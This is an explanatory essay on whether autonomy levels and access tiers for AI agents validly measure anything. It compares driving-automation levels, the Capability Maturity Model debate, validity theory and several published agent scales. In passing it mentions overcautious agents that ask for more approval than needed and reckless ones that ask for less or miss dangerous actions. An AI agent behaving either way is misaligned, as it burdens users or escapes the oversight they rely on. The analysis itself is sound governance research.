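# Do autonomy and access levels for AI agents measure anything valid?

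## Where agent levels come from and what validity means

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions in pursuit of a goal, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. A coding agent, for example, reads and edits the files of a software project and runs commands on the programmer's computer. Companies, researchers and public bodies sort agents into autonomy levels, which are ranked by how far an agent acts without human involvement. They also use access tiers, which are based on what tools, data and systems an agent can reach and what it may do to them. Some of them now want to attach duties or certificates to these categories. Whether the categories measure anything well enough to justify this is an empirical question, and software engineers argued over a very similar one in the 1990s.

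A coding agent in its most cautious setting proposes a command, such as deleting a folder of old files, and waits for the programmer to read and approve it. If the programmer changes one setting, the same agent runs every command without asking. The model, files and tools are the same, but a person is much less involved, so most people would give the second version a higher autonomy level. If the programmer then gives the agent the password to the company's live customer database, its access increases but its autonomy stays the same.

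Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) built a scale on this observation in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they treat it as a choice separate from the agent's capability. They name their five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which in their usage depends partly on the tools an agent has. An agent that can call only a calculator but runs unsupervised all day has low agency and high autonomy.

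*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of "agent" in research, and leading companies stress different properties. OpenAI calls agents "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether a language model directs its own process and tool use. A coding agent that stops at every command hardly qualifies under OpenAI's definition, which makes independence part of being an agent, but it probably qualifies under Anthropic's. Anyone designing a scale has to settle what counts as an agent before deciding what belongs at the lowest level.

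### From undersea vehicles to driving levels

Numbered levels of automation go back to research on remote control. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate submersible vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and how that control varies with the degree of automation. The ten-level scale that grew out of this work runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. Sean Falconer, of the software vendor Confluent, quotes some of the levels in between in a survey of autonomy scales for VentureBeat, using a later version by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. At level 3 the computer narrows the options to a few, at level 6 it allows the human a limited time to veto, and at level 9 it informs the human only if it decides to. The coding agent that waits for a keypress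 would be at level 5, where the computer carries out its suggestion once the human approves. But each level describes how a person and a computer share one decision, while a coding agent may make hundreds of decisions in an afternoon, some with approval and some without, and the scale has no rule for combining them into a single level.

The best-known scale today is the one for cars. SAE International, an engineering society, first issued it in 2014 as J3016. The 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, defines six levels. A feature's level depends on which parts of the driving the system performs and on whether it works only under set conditions, such as on motorways or at low speeds. SAE calls these conditions the operational design domain.

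| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching the road and reacting | Fallback when something fails | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Driver and system (system does one of the two) | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | A user who stands ready to take over | Limited |
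| 4 | High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The committee wrote that levels are "Assigned, Rather than Measured" because no complete set of tests could verify a feature's level. The level instead expresses the manufacturer's design intent. A person who falls asleep behind the wheel of a Level 3 car still has the role of the user who stands ready to take over. The committee also called the levels "Nominal, Rather than Ordinal", meaning that they name categories and do not imply that Level 4 is better or more sophisticated than Level 3.

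Part of the reason is in the last column of the table. The user's role and the driving conditions are separate axes, and the committee says it combined them into one for simplicity. An airport shuttle on an enclosed course counts as Level 4, and such shuttles have run for decades, but a Level 3 feature that handles mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to build.

Designers of agent scales borrowed the idea of numbered levels and changed what the levels describe. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, awards stars for how much of a program's flow the model controls. In Falconer's summary, a model gets no stars if its output is only displayed, one if it picks between fixed paths, two if it chooses a tool and its inputs, three if it also decides whether to continue, and four if it writes and runs entirely new code. By that description, both versions of the coding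 agent can earn four stars, since the rating doesn't depend on the approval prompt.

On Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale, an agent's level depends heavily on its prompt, but the right level is still not obvious. They write that a capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. However, Falconer describes the user at their level 4, the approver, as giving a yes or no before the agent proceeds. A rater using that summary would put the cautious coding agent one level below the top.

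Other researchers assess systems on several dimensions instead of using a single number. In its framework for drones and other unmanned systems, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology rates independence from humans, mission complexity and environmental complexity on separate axes. Lassiter and Bent likewise treat autonomy as one of five dimensions of what they call agenticness, which also include learning and goal-directed behaviour, and they collect separate metrics for each. Separate measures are less convenient than a label such as "level 3", and that convenience is much of the reason ladders are popular.

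### The Capability Maturity Model

Agent scales are too new to have much of a record as a basis for rules. The Capability Maturity Model (CMM) has a long one. A maturity model is a ranked scale of how well developed an organisation's practices are, and the CMM ranks organisations that write software. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that the US Department of Defense funds, began work on it in 1986. Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1993), in *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1*, describe five levels:

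1. Initial: work is ad hoc, and success depends on individuals.
2. Repeatable: managers track cost, schedule and functionality well enough to repeat earlier successes on similar projects.
3. Defined: the organisation has one documented standard process, and every project uses a tailored version of it.
4. Managed: the organisation measures its process and the quality of its products in detail, and controls both by the numbers.
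5. Optimizing: the organisation uses those measurements, and trials of new ideas, to keep improving the process.

Unlike SAE's committee, which disclaimed any ranking, Paulk and colleagues wrote that their five levels "define an ordinal scale". An ordinal scale ranks categories without giving meaning to the distances between them, so a level 4 organisation is more mature than a level 2 organisation, but not necessarily twice as mature. They also made checkable claims that each level lays the foundation for the next and that an organisation's process capability, the range of results it can expect from its way of working, helps to predict how its next project will turn out.

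The SEI had intended its first maturity questionnaire as a simple tool for finding weak spots, but the Defense Department had teams of evaluators grade bidders against the model before the checking was done. By March 1998 these evaluations were so frequent that the department published a guide, *Reuse of Software Capability Evaluations in Source Selection* (1998), to stop its agencies from repeatedly evaluating the same contractors. The CMMI Institute, which runs the model's successor, quotes a 1999 memo that made full compliance with level 3, or its equivalent, the department's goal for its largest acquisition programmes. In January 2001, *DOD to focus on improving software management* (Onley, 2001) reported that an undersecretary of defense had told engineers the department would emphasize contractors at level 3 or higher, along with strong past performance.

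Bollinger and McGowan raised early objections in *A critical look at software capability evaluations* (1991). They examined the grading behind the contractor evaluations, particularly its statistical reliability, and concluded that the system was so flawed that the department should abandon it rather than try to repair it. In *A Critical Look at Software Capability Evaluations: An Update* (2009), they recalled that the evaluators had set a company's level from 85 yes/no questions. They called this "an astonishingly sparse data set" for a label that could bar a company from bidding on federal contracts. They judged the successor model less harshly, describing it as a set of necessary but insufficient conditions for important software.

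Humphrey and Curtis, two of the people behind the model, replied at once in *Comments on "a critical look"* (1991). They argued that the critique contained a serious flaw, and pointed to the SEI's instructions to evaluators on awarding contracts. Curtis later explained in *A Mature View of the CMM* that the SEI trained evaluators to compare bidders by their profile of strengths and weaknesses, not to score levels. That is a fair defence of the method as the SEI taught it, but a much weaker defence of the level as a number once a government department has named level 3 as its goal.

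Bach (1994), who had worked as a process specialist at the software company Borland, criticized the model from the commercial side of the industry in *The Immaturity of CMM*. He argued that it rested on the experience of knowledgeable people, not a formal theory, so a rival model that drew on other knowledgeable people would have an equal claim. He found "only vague empirical support" for the CMM, because success stories from companies that used it might only show that people who work together on anything tend to do better. Nobody had compared it with alternatives under controlled conditions. Microsoft and Borland were thriving even though both were at level 1 by the model's criteria.

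Bach also doubted the order of the levels. The model placed defect prevention at level 5, yet Borland already reviewed its finished projects to learn from its mistakes, and he thought that most and perhaps all of the model's practices could be useful at level 1. Curtis replied that nothing in the model forbids a company to adopt a practice early, but the practice may not last. Peer review of code is powerful, he wrote, but it is among the first practices dropped when a project gets an absurdly short schedule, and the management discipline of level 2 protects it. This is a good answer, but it narrows the claim, because the levels would then rank practices by what they need to survive pressure, not organisations by how well they develop software.

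### Four tests and the meaning of validity

Bollinger and McGowan's complaint is about reliability. *SPICE: An Empiricist's Perspective*, a paper on trials of another method for assessing software processes, defines reliability as the extent of random error in a measurement procedure. To test the reliability of agent levels, several raters independently assign a level to the same agent in the same configuration. If their answers differ, the level depends partly on who did the rating. The Defense Department's 1998 guide acknowledged this problem in its own evaluations. Agencies could reuse an earlier team's observations but generally not its ratings, since two teams might rate the same observations differently.

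Agreement between raters is the natural first test because random error in the scores limits the results of every later test. In classical test theory, the correlation between a score and any outcome cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. If the reliability is 0.5, the correlation can be at most about 0.71, even if the property itself correlates perfectly with the outcome.

Bach's doubts about defect prevention lead to a test of order, in which an agent at a higher level should have more of the same property than an agent at a lower one. If a level 3 agent discussed its plan with the user and then worked unattended for six hours, while a level 4 agent stopped for approval every ten minutes, the scale's designers would have to explain in what sense the level 4 agent is more autonomous.

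His thriving level 1 companies raise a different problem, predictive validity, which is how well a score forecasts a later outcome. For agents, the outcomes of most interest are incidents such as deleted data or leaked passwords. Even if raters agreed perfectly on the levels and the levels rose in a sensible order, they might not help an insurer predict how often agents delete the wrong folder.

The remaining test is resistance to gaming. It comes from what Bach called "level envy", the pursuit of a higher level instead of a better process. With agents, vendors may instead pursue a lower level if higher ones bring duties. A vendor could lower its agent's rating by adding an approval prompt that users soon click through by reflex, which would hardly increase human involvement.

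Construct validity underlies all four. A construct is the property that a scale's makers claim to measure, and construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects that property and not something else. Agreement between raters cannot establish it alone. Raters who all read the level off the agent's settings menu will agree every time, even about a programmer who approves two hundred commands in a day without reading one. Their rating is right if autonomy means the involvement that the developer designed for, as it does for Feng, McDonald and Zhang, but not if it means the involvement that takes place.

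The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that validity is a property of the inferences people draw from a score and the actions they base on it, not of the scale itself, and that each of these needs its own support. Michael Kane, who also worked on educational testing, turned this idea into a procedure in which people write out the claims that lead from an observation to a decision, then look for the weak ones. For the coding agent, the first claim is that its settings place it at a particular level. The second is that other raters, on other days, would reach the same level. The third is that the level corresponds to how the agent behaves in real use, and the fourth is that this behaviour justifies a decision, such as requiring a trained supervisor from level 4 upwards. A regulator needs support for all four claims, while two designers who want a quick word for how often their product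 should interrupt people need only the first one or two.

Some measurement theorists reject this view. Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2004 that a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the score, regardless of how people use the result. This sets a stricter requirement for the construct than most scale designers have tried to meet. Even if a measure of autonomy were valid in this sense, it would not show that highly autonomous agents need extra rules, so a regulator would have to justify those rules separately.

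In Messick's terms, the two sides in the quarrel over the CMM were partly arguing about different uses of the model, and evidence for one use would not have settled the other. Bach objected to the model as a general guide to improvement. He said that it might suit the evaluation of government contractors, but that he did not know. Curtis defended it as a guide to improvement and denied that it was originally devised to evaluate bidders, although the 1993 report he co-wrote traces the work to a request for a way to assess federal contractors.

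The SAE levels show that a scale can be useful for communication but unsuitable for some kinds of regulation. SAE International says its levels are meant to help people communicate clearly and to help with questions of scope in laws and standards. Its committee warns against calling a feature unsafe because it falls short of Level 4. A lawmaker can therefore use the levels to say which cars a statute covers, but would need separate evidence to rank those cars by danger. The same issue arises for agents in Feng, McDonald and Zhang's proposal that an outside body issue autonomy certificates, which would tell other developers how an agent behaves and feed into risk assessments. Their five levels may already work as a vocabulary for designers, but a certificate could lead people who have never seen the agent to rely on its level.

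## Stating what an autonomy scale measures and what it rates

Before anyone can validate an autonomy scale, they have to write down what property it measures, what kind of thing receives a level, and what decision the level will support. Otherwise, later results are hard to interpret. Suppose one rater places a coding agent at level 2 and another places it at level 4. One of them may have made a mistake, which is the kind of error an agreement study is meant to detect. But they may also have rated the agent under different settings, one with the approval prompt on and the other with it off. Or one of them may have given the agent extra credit for being good at programming. The agreement statistic would be the same in all three cases.

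For the coding agent, a company might write that the level describes how often the agent stops for the programmer, that it applies to one installation with its current settings, and that managers will use it to decide which installations need a trained supervisor. Under this definition, the quality of the model would not affect the level, a change of settings would require a new rating, and evidence that the level helps courts assign blame would be irrelevant. Most published scales provide only part of such a statement, and they differ more in what they measure than their similar numbering suggests.

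### The five user roles

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang show how a developer can choose an agent's autonomy, meaning how far it is designed to work without its user. They imagine a user asking at every level how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022, while the agent's model, tools and computer stay the same.

At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search queries, summarizes a report when the user presses a button, and offers to complete lines of code. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it directly, and the two divide the work. For example, the user might hand over the reading and keep the data analysis. The user can take over any of the agent's tasks at any time.

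At level 3, the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks which areas of the literature to explore further. The user can pause it, comment and request changes, but may have no way to take control or edit its output. At level 4, the user is an approver. The agent displays its plan without inviting comments, and contacts the user only when it meets an obstacle it can't get past, such as a login screen, or needs approval for something consequential. At level 5, the user is an observer, who can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch but can't otherwise affect the work.

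| Level | User's role | Controls the agent must have | Products that Feng, McDonald and Zhang placed there in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user manages the plan and invokes or approves actions | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| 2 | Collaborator | Control can pass both ways, and both sides can see progress | OpenAI Operator |
| 3 | Consultant | Ways to collect detailed feedback, beyond a yes or no | Gemini Deep Research, GitHub Copilot Agent |
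| 4 | Approver | Requests for approval of consequential actions, on conditions the user can set | Devin, Manus |
| 5 | Observer | Emergency off-switch | The AI Scientist |

Feng, McDonald and Zhang define capability as performance on benchmarks and keep it separate from both autonomy and agency. A weak agent can work unattended on a simple, well-defined task, so a higher autonomy level doesn't mean a more capable agent.

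A regulator could easily miss that, in Feng, McDonald and Zhang's definition of autonomy, the "user" may be another AI system. A coding agent that checks every step with a second agent has low autonomy by this definition, even if no person sees any of the work. The definition suits engineers who want to predict how agents will work together, which is one of its intended uses, but it would be a poor basis for a rule about human oversight.

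Each level also combines several features that can vary separately: who makes the plan, whether the user can take over, and when the agent has to stop. The cautious coding agent makes its own plan, as at level 3. The programmer can open and change the same files at any moment, as at level 2, and the agent needs approval before every command, as at level 1. The full description of the scale rules out level 4, because a level 4 agent asks only about obstacles and consequential actions, though a short summary might suggest that level for any agent that waits for a yes or no. But the full description doesn't settle whether the agent belongs at level 1, 2 or 3. A validator would have to add a rule, such as taking the lowest level that any feature indicates, or score the features separately.

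### What rival scales measure

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, likewise treat autonomy as one dimension among several, next to efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They combine the four into a profile for each kind of agent. Their autonomy levels, which Lassiter and Bent set out in their survey, come from the SAE driving levels and describe independence from a principal, the person or organisation the agent works for:

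1. Restricted: the system can do one automated task, and the principal directly oversees everything else.
2. Partial: it can do a range of tasks, but the principal must stay ready to take control.
3. Intermediate: it can do most tasks independently but needs the principal for critical decisions.
4. High: it can do every task alone in certain circumstances, and the principal keeps oversight outside them.
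5. Full: it can do every task without oversight.

Almost every step on this list depends partly on how many tasks an agent can do. The unsupervised calculator agent, which Feng, McDonald and Zhang would rate as highly autonomous, looks like a case of restricted autonomy here because it does only one thing. The profile also rates this breadth separately, under generality, so it partly counts breadth twice.

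Two autonomy scales use the same level names differently. On a scale by Morris and colleagues, reproduced by Lassiter and Bent, level 2 is "AI as a consultant" and level 3 is "AI as a collaborator". On Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale, the user is the collaborator at level 2 and the consultant at level 3. A rater trained on one scale could easily misread the other.

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, use the word for a different property. They estimate how complex a task is by counting the steps in its workflow, after merging low-level actions such as individual clicks. They then calculate an agent's success rate SR(k) on tasks with k steps, choose a required success rate H, and define

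Autonomy = max {k : SR(k) ≥ H}.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of one-step tasks, 88% of two-step tasks, 81% of three-step tasks and 64% of four-step tasks. If H is 80%, its autonomy is 3. Wang and colleagues describe this as a capability boundary, which is useful for deciding what to delegate. If an agent falls short of 80% on a whole programming task, they recommend splitting the task into simpler pieces and delegating those. But the score doesn't measure whether anyone supervises the agent in practice.

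The formula takes the highest complexity at which the agent passes, even if the agent fails at a lower one. If the success rate on two-step tasks fell from 88% to 70%, the agent's autonomy would still be 3. This could matter because Wang and colleagues found that agents struggled to find information and coordinate with others particularly on simpler tasks. Their measure of complexity is also imperfect. When they had a language model compare tasks from adjacent levels, it judged the higher-level task more complex in 82.6% of comparisons.

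*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025), written for the European think tank interface, proposes five levels of agent autonomy. The classification is meant to help courts and insurers decide who is liable when an agent causes harm. It is modelled on British law on self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the manufacturer or software developer, not the person in the driver's seat, is responsible for offences that result from the way a car drives itself. The levels for agents are based on how general the agent's functions are, whether the user or the system decides when and how the agent acts, and how much access it has to outside tools and environments.

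This construct includes access, which Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat as part of agency. Including it is arguably right for liability, because what a user could reasonably have prevented depends on what the agent could reach. But the components can conflict. The calculator agent has a narrow function and almost no access, although it also has no supervision. A court couldn't tell from a single level which of these facts produced it.

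The proposal by Soder and colleagues is also ambiguous about level 3. Their summary counts it among the intermediate levels, where responsibility begins to move towards developers, but a later rule of thumb leaves liability with users at levels 1 to 3. They acknowledge that turning the levels into measurements remains a key challenge, and they leave open how to define when a user is "in charge" of an agent.

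Some medical scales also include risk in the level itself. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* classifies systems by capability, delegated authority, human oversight and the associated clinical risk. If raters consider risk when they assign a level, systems at high levels will look riskier partly because risk helped determine their level. A regulator would learn little from a study that found this pattern, and anyone who wanted to use the scale to predict harm would first have to remove risk from the rating.

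Policy schemes differ in the same way. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has four grades of what it calls "action autonomy", which Lassiter and Bent also list. In the lowest grade, the system recommends actions and a human decides whether to take them. In the second, it proposes an action and proceeds only with approval. In the third, it acts unless a human stops it, and in the highest, it acts with no human involvement. This construct is close to that of Feng, McDonald and Zhang but narrower, because it covers who controls an action and leaves out who makes the plan. The cautious coding agent clearly belongs in the second grade.

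In January 2026, Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information announced a framework for companies that deploy agents, in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework advises companies to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and to define checkpoints for human approval, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*. The government published a revised version in May. Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems* reports that the revision advises organisations to assess each use by data access, access to external systems, level of autonomy and task complexity. Singapore therefore lists separately the factors that Soder and colleagues combine. A company following this advice would still need a way to judge autonomy, but it would not have to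 combine autonomy with the other factors in a single number.

According to Soder and colleagues, the EU AI Act instead sorts general-purpose models by capability, for which training compute can serve as a rough proxy, and many other systems by use. Hiring and law enforcement count as high-risk uses, so an agent that ranks job applicants would be high-risk whether or not a recruiter approves each step. Soder and colleagues regard this as a weakness for general-purpose agents, which may help to rank applicants and also book flights.

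| Scheme | What determines the level or category | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Feng, McDonald and Zhang | How little the developer designed the user to be involved | Designing agents and assessing their risks |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | How many tasks the agent can do without its principal | Profiles of agents for governance |
| Wang and colleagues | The most complex tasks the agent can do alone at a set success rate | Choosing tasks to delegate |
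| Soder and colleagues | Generality, user control and access, combined | Allocating liability |
| OECD | How much say a human has over the system's actions | Classifying AI systems |
| Singapore's framework | No combined level: autonomy is one factor beside data access, system access and task complexity | Risk assessment by companies |
| EU AI Act | Capability for general-purpose models, purpose for high-risk uses | Legal obligations |

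Validating one of these schemes would provide little evidence about the others. For example, if agents at high levels on Wang and colleagues' scale caused fewer accidents, this might show that skilled agents make fewer mistakes, but it would not justify removing the approval prompt.

### Assisted evaluation

A clear definition doesn't guarantee that a test will measure the property defined. Feng, McDonald and Zhang needed a way for outsiders to check a developer's claim about an agent's level, since they want independent bodies to certify it. One option is to inspect the agent's code, as Cihon and colleagues have proposed, but they object that code alone doesn't capture how an agent and its user interact. They also reject ordinary benchmarks, because a developer can change an agent's autonomy while its capability stays the same. Instead they sketch a procedure called assisted evaluation,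 in which a user stands by to help:

1. The evaluator sets a success threshold and runs the agent on benchmark tasks with no help. If it reaches the threshold on all the main tasks, it is at level 5.
2. If it falls short, the user starts to approve and reject its steps, as at level 4. If that isn't enough, the user adds the kind of advice that a consultant gives at level 3, and so on down the scale.
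3. The evaluator stops when the agent reaches the threshold, and assigns a level from a log of what the user had to do.

The procedure finds the least help an agent needs to reach a chosen success rate, which depends heavily on how good the agent is. For example, an agent might complete 45% of its tasks alone, 60% with approvals, 75% with advice and 90% with a close collaborator. It would be at level 4 with a threshold of 50%, level 3 with 70% and level 2 with 80%. If the developer then installed a better model that completed 95% alone, the agent would move to level 5, even though the approval settings and the rest of the user's role hadn't changed.

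Assisted evaluation is very similar to Wang and colleagues' method. Both rely on a success threshold, but Wang and colleagues keep human help at zero and make the tasks harder, while assisted evaluation keeps the tasks the same and increases the help. This similarity is awkward for a scale whose designers insist that autonomy and capability need separate measurements.

It also gives careless agents misleading labels. A coding agent that never asks and often deletes the wrong folder would fail the unassisted round. It might succeed only with a collaborator watching closely, so it would receive level 2. If an office then ran it unattended, the label would wrongly suggest that someone was supervising it.

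The problem seems to come from a small shift in the argument. Feng, McDonald and Zhang first write that an evaluation should measure how much involvement an agent requests to complete a task, but their procedure is meant to find the minimum involvement it needs. An overcautious agent requests far more than it needs, and a reckless one requests less.

The best defence of this procedure is that the evaluator tests the agent as the developer built it. If the developer made the agent wait for approval before every command, it will wait forever in the unassisted round and fail, however capable its model is, so the result does depend on design. For an agent that accepts help at every level, the result is the lower of two limits: the highest level at which the design lets it proceed, and the highest level at which it is competent enough to reach the threshold. Design would set the result for a very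 capable model that needs strict approval, but competence set it in the example above.

This defence also suggests a fix, which is to choose tasks so easy that the agent completes all of them when its approval prompts are off. Any level below 5 would then have to come from the design rather than from limited competence. The evaluator could also record how often the agent stops, and for what, on the tasks it completes.

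Without a change like this, the errors tend to go in an unsafe direction. The certificates that Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose would set a maximum level for an agent, but an agent rated level 3 because the test was hard for it may well work at level 4 or 5 on its users' easier everyday jobs. The procedure also gives no level to an agent that fails alone and can't accept input, because the evaluator has no way to increase the help.

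Their method of saving time can also go wrong. Running all five rounds takes a long time, so they suggest starting at the level where the evaluator expects the agent to be, then reducing the help if it succeeds and increasing it if it fails. This assumes that more help never hurts, but they also say that users may introduce errors when the material is too complex for them to follow. An agent that would have passed alone could fail at level 3 because of a user's bad advice, and the evaluator would then increase the help.

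Even a repaired test couldn't completely separate design from capability. Many agents have no fixed list of points where they must stop, so the model has to judge which actions are consequential enough to need approval. Under the same instructions, a model that is bad at recognizing danger will ask for approval less often, so its worse judgment gives it more autonomy in use. Feng, McDonald and Zhang list deciding which actions need approval as an open problem for level 4 agents, and they accept that capability can influence autonomy. Their claim that developers can choose an autonomy level still holds, but a developer's stated choice is only a prediction of how the agent will behave, and evaluators should check it.

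### Product, deployment or single action

Feng, McDonald and Zhang gave each of their example products one level. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied the same scale to a larger group of 30 agents and often had to assign a range of levels. The Index records 45 facts about each product, such as its developer, its approval requirements and its safety tests. The team relied on public documents and demonstrations, tried some products' interfaces, and ran no experiments on the agents' behaviour.

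ChatGPT Agent, which browses websites and runs code for its user, received levels 2 to 4. Perplexity's Comet, an agent built into a web browser, received levels 4 to 5. HubSpot Breeze, which companies use to build agents for tasks such as sales and customer support, received levels 1 to 3 while someone designs an agent and level 5 once that agent is running. The coding agent Claude Code received levels 1 to 4, so a buyer can rule out only one of the five levels.

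These ranges have different causes, and a validator would have to treat them differently. ChatGPT Agent works alone on some steps but asks for approval on sensitive ones, such as checkout on a shopping site, so its level varies from action to action. Claude Code's range comes largely from a setting. Staufer and colleagues compare its planning mode to a simple chatbot, but with automatic approval on, it can take many steps without asking. The HubSpot entry covers two separate activities, and an average of their levels would not describe either one. A person sets up the agent by filling in a template with some help from the software, and a database change later triggers the finished agent, perhaps with nobody present.

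For products that let customers build their own agents, the Index team assessed the most capable version that a customer could readily configure. This is a reasonable convention for a public catalogue, and it means raters know which version to assess. But a level of 5 then describes what some customer could set up, and perhaps not what most customers have. HubSpot's product, for example, requires approval for actions by default.

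The team also had a second annotator review every entry, and settled 37 discrepancies among 1,350 fields by discussion. That count is weak evidence of how well the annotators agreed on autonomy, because the fields include simple facts such as prices and company names.

Staufer and colleagues included only products with at least intermediate autonomy as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define it, and stated that this corresponds to level 2 on the five-level scale. That match is doubtful, because an agent with intermediate autonomy does most tasks independently and needs its principal only for critical decisions, whereas at level 2 the user and the agent plan together and share the work. Intermediate autonomy sounds more like level 3 or 4. A closely supervised product could therefore meet one definition and fail the other, even though one of the people who designed the five levels also co-wrote the Index.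 The two works also use "autonomy" a little differently, since the Index means automation without a human in the loop, while the five-level scale allows the user to be a machine. Having raters apply both scales to the same agents would test whether levels can be converted from one to the other.

Rating deployments instead of products would remove much of the spread. A deployment is one agent in one configuration, with given permissions, users and tasks. Claude Code in planning mode would be one deployment, and Claude Code with automatic approval on a company's main codebase would be another. Feng, McDonald and Zhang suggest something similar in their discussion of certificates, which they tie to an agent's model, prompts, tools and operating environment. Adding a database tool would require renewing the certificate, since the agent could then seek approval in new situations. Rating deployments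 would require many more ratings, and they would go out of date quickly. A deployment of ChatGPT Agent would also still have a range, because in the same configuration the agent buys some things with approval and reads web pages without it.

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, November 2026) presents a scale for medicine that classifies each "task-action pair" within its workflow. At A0 the system supplies information, and at A1 it gives advice. At A2 it prepares something executable, such as a drug order, and a person must authorize each one before release. At A3 it may act within set bounds without a person authorizing each case, and A4 covers adaptive, autonomous management. The same software could therefore be at A2 when it prepares prescriptions for a doctor to sign and at A3 when it sends appointment reminders, without needing an overall level.

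Liu and Liu set the level using two fairly concrete features: whether the system has the authority to execute the action, and whether a human authorizes the specific case. They also record the system's influence on decisions, how far its actions extend in time and how adaptable its scope is, but only to describe the configuration. This avoids much of the bundling in the other scales.

Liu and Liu also require the authorization at A2 to be informed. A doctor who signs forty orders in a minute probably doesn't meet that condition, so a rater can't determine the level from a settings page and may have to watch people work. This requirement brings the construct closer to actual oversight but makes consistent rating harder. Liu and Liu say their examples illustrate the reasoning "without establishing reliability", and they call for independent tests of whether people classify the same cases alike.

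Rating single actions has its own drawbacks. A coding agent with 20 kinds of action and 10 kinds of task would need 200 ratings, and people will eventually want a summary. If the agent reads 300 files without asking and requests approval for two deletions, both its most common rating and its highest rating would make it look highly autonomous. A summary that gave more weight to harmful actions would make it look cautious. Each way of summarizing is a separate scale, and its validity has to be shown separately. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in clinical care, summarizes autonomy as low, assistant, task-based or high. Because a single label can hide important differences, it also recommends separate reports on what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the workflow proceeds without continuous input, and who sets goals, approves risky actions and remains accountable.

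For most validation studies, the deployment is probably the best default unit to rate. Someone can list its settings, two raters can examine the same deployment, and companies can count the incidents in it. Raters could separately rate a few actions that could do serious harm, such as deleting data or sending money.

### One coding agent on three scales

Rating one deployment on several scales shows the effect of these choices most clearly. The example here is a coding agent that runs every command without asking for permission. It works in a single project folder, can visit only a short list of approved websites, and stops to ask a question if its instructions are unclear. Its assumed success rates are those in the earlier example, so it reaches 80% on tasks of up to three steps.

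Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale puts the agent at level 4, because it involves the programmer only when it gets stuck. It would also be at about level 4 for Soder and colleagues, who include limits on the domains an agent can use among the checks that may reduce risk at that level. Wang and colleagues' formula gives 3, but this is a count of workflow steps, and the scale has no fixed top. Three changes to the deployment show that neither the apparent agreement between the first two scales nor the apparently slightly lower rating on the third means much.

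| Change to the starting deployment | Feng, McDonald and Zhang | Soder and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | About 4 | 3 |
| The programmer must approve every command | Between 1 and 3 | Lower, probably 3 | 3 |
| The agent gets the open web and the customer database | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| A better model replaces the old one | 4 | About 4 | 4 |

The approval prompt lowers the first two levels because both depend on the user's control. It does not change the third, which is scored on benchmark tasks, not on one programmer's settings. How far the first level falls depends on which feature of the agent the rater treats as decisive.

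Wider access changes only the second. Soder and colleagues associate level 5 with very open-ended access and few opportunities for oversight, and both now apply to the agent. The better model changes only the third, assuming its success rate on four-step tasks rises from 64% to above 80%.

However, the first column describes the scale as its designers define it. If an evaluator used assisted evaluation instead, the last row could differ. If the old model missed the evaluation's threshold even with approvals, the agent would have started below level 4, and the better model would have raised its level. The definition and the test would then give different levels for the same deployment, and a validator would have to decide which to validate.

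Which scale to use depends on the decision. A manager who wants to know which programmers can no longer see what their agents are doing needs something like the first column. A programmer deciding whether to hand over a four-step task needs the last column. An insurer may prefer the middle one, but would have to find out why the level was high before setting a price, because a lack of supervision and a connection to the customer database call for different precautions. On the first scale, the agent stays at level 4 when it gains access to the customer database, although a single bad command could then do far more damage, so anyone who relies on that scale needs a separate record of what the agent can reach.

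## Recording what an agent can reach

A record of access has to distinguish agents that can do serious damage from those that can't, however closely they are supervised. An agent that can use only a calculator can do almost no damage, even if it runs unsupervised all day. A coding agent that asks before every command can still delete a company's customer records if the programmer approves the wrong command.

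OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, defines three terms. An agent's "reachable surface" is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the places it can send things. Its "effective blast radius" is the harm that remains possible with the company's controls in place. Its "maximum completed effect" is the most consequential thing it can do before someone or something else has to make a decision.

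Only the reachable surface is strictly access. The maximum completed effect also depends on autonomy, because an approval prompt lowers it. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarizes customer cases and drafts replies. If a person must approve each message, the agent can't send one alone, but it has already read the sensitive records by the time it asks. Most published classifications of access, which come as ladders, checklists or grids, mix these quantities.
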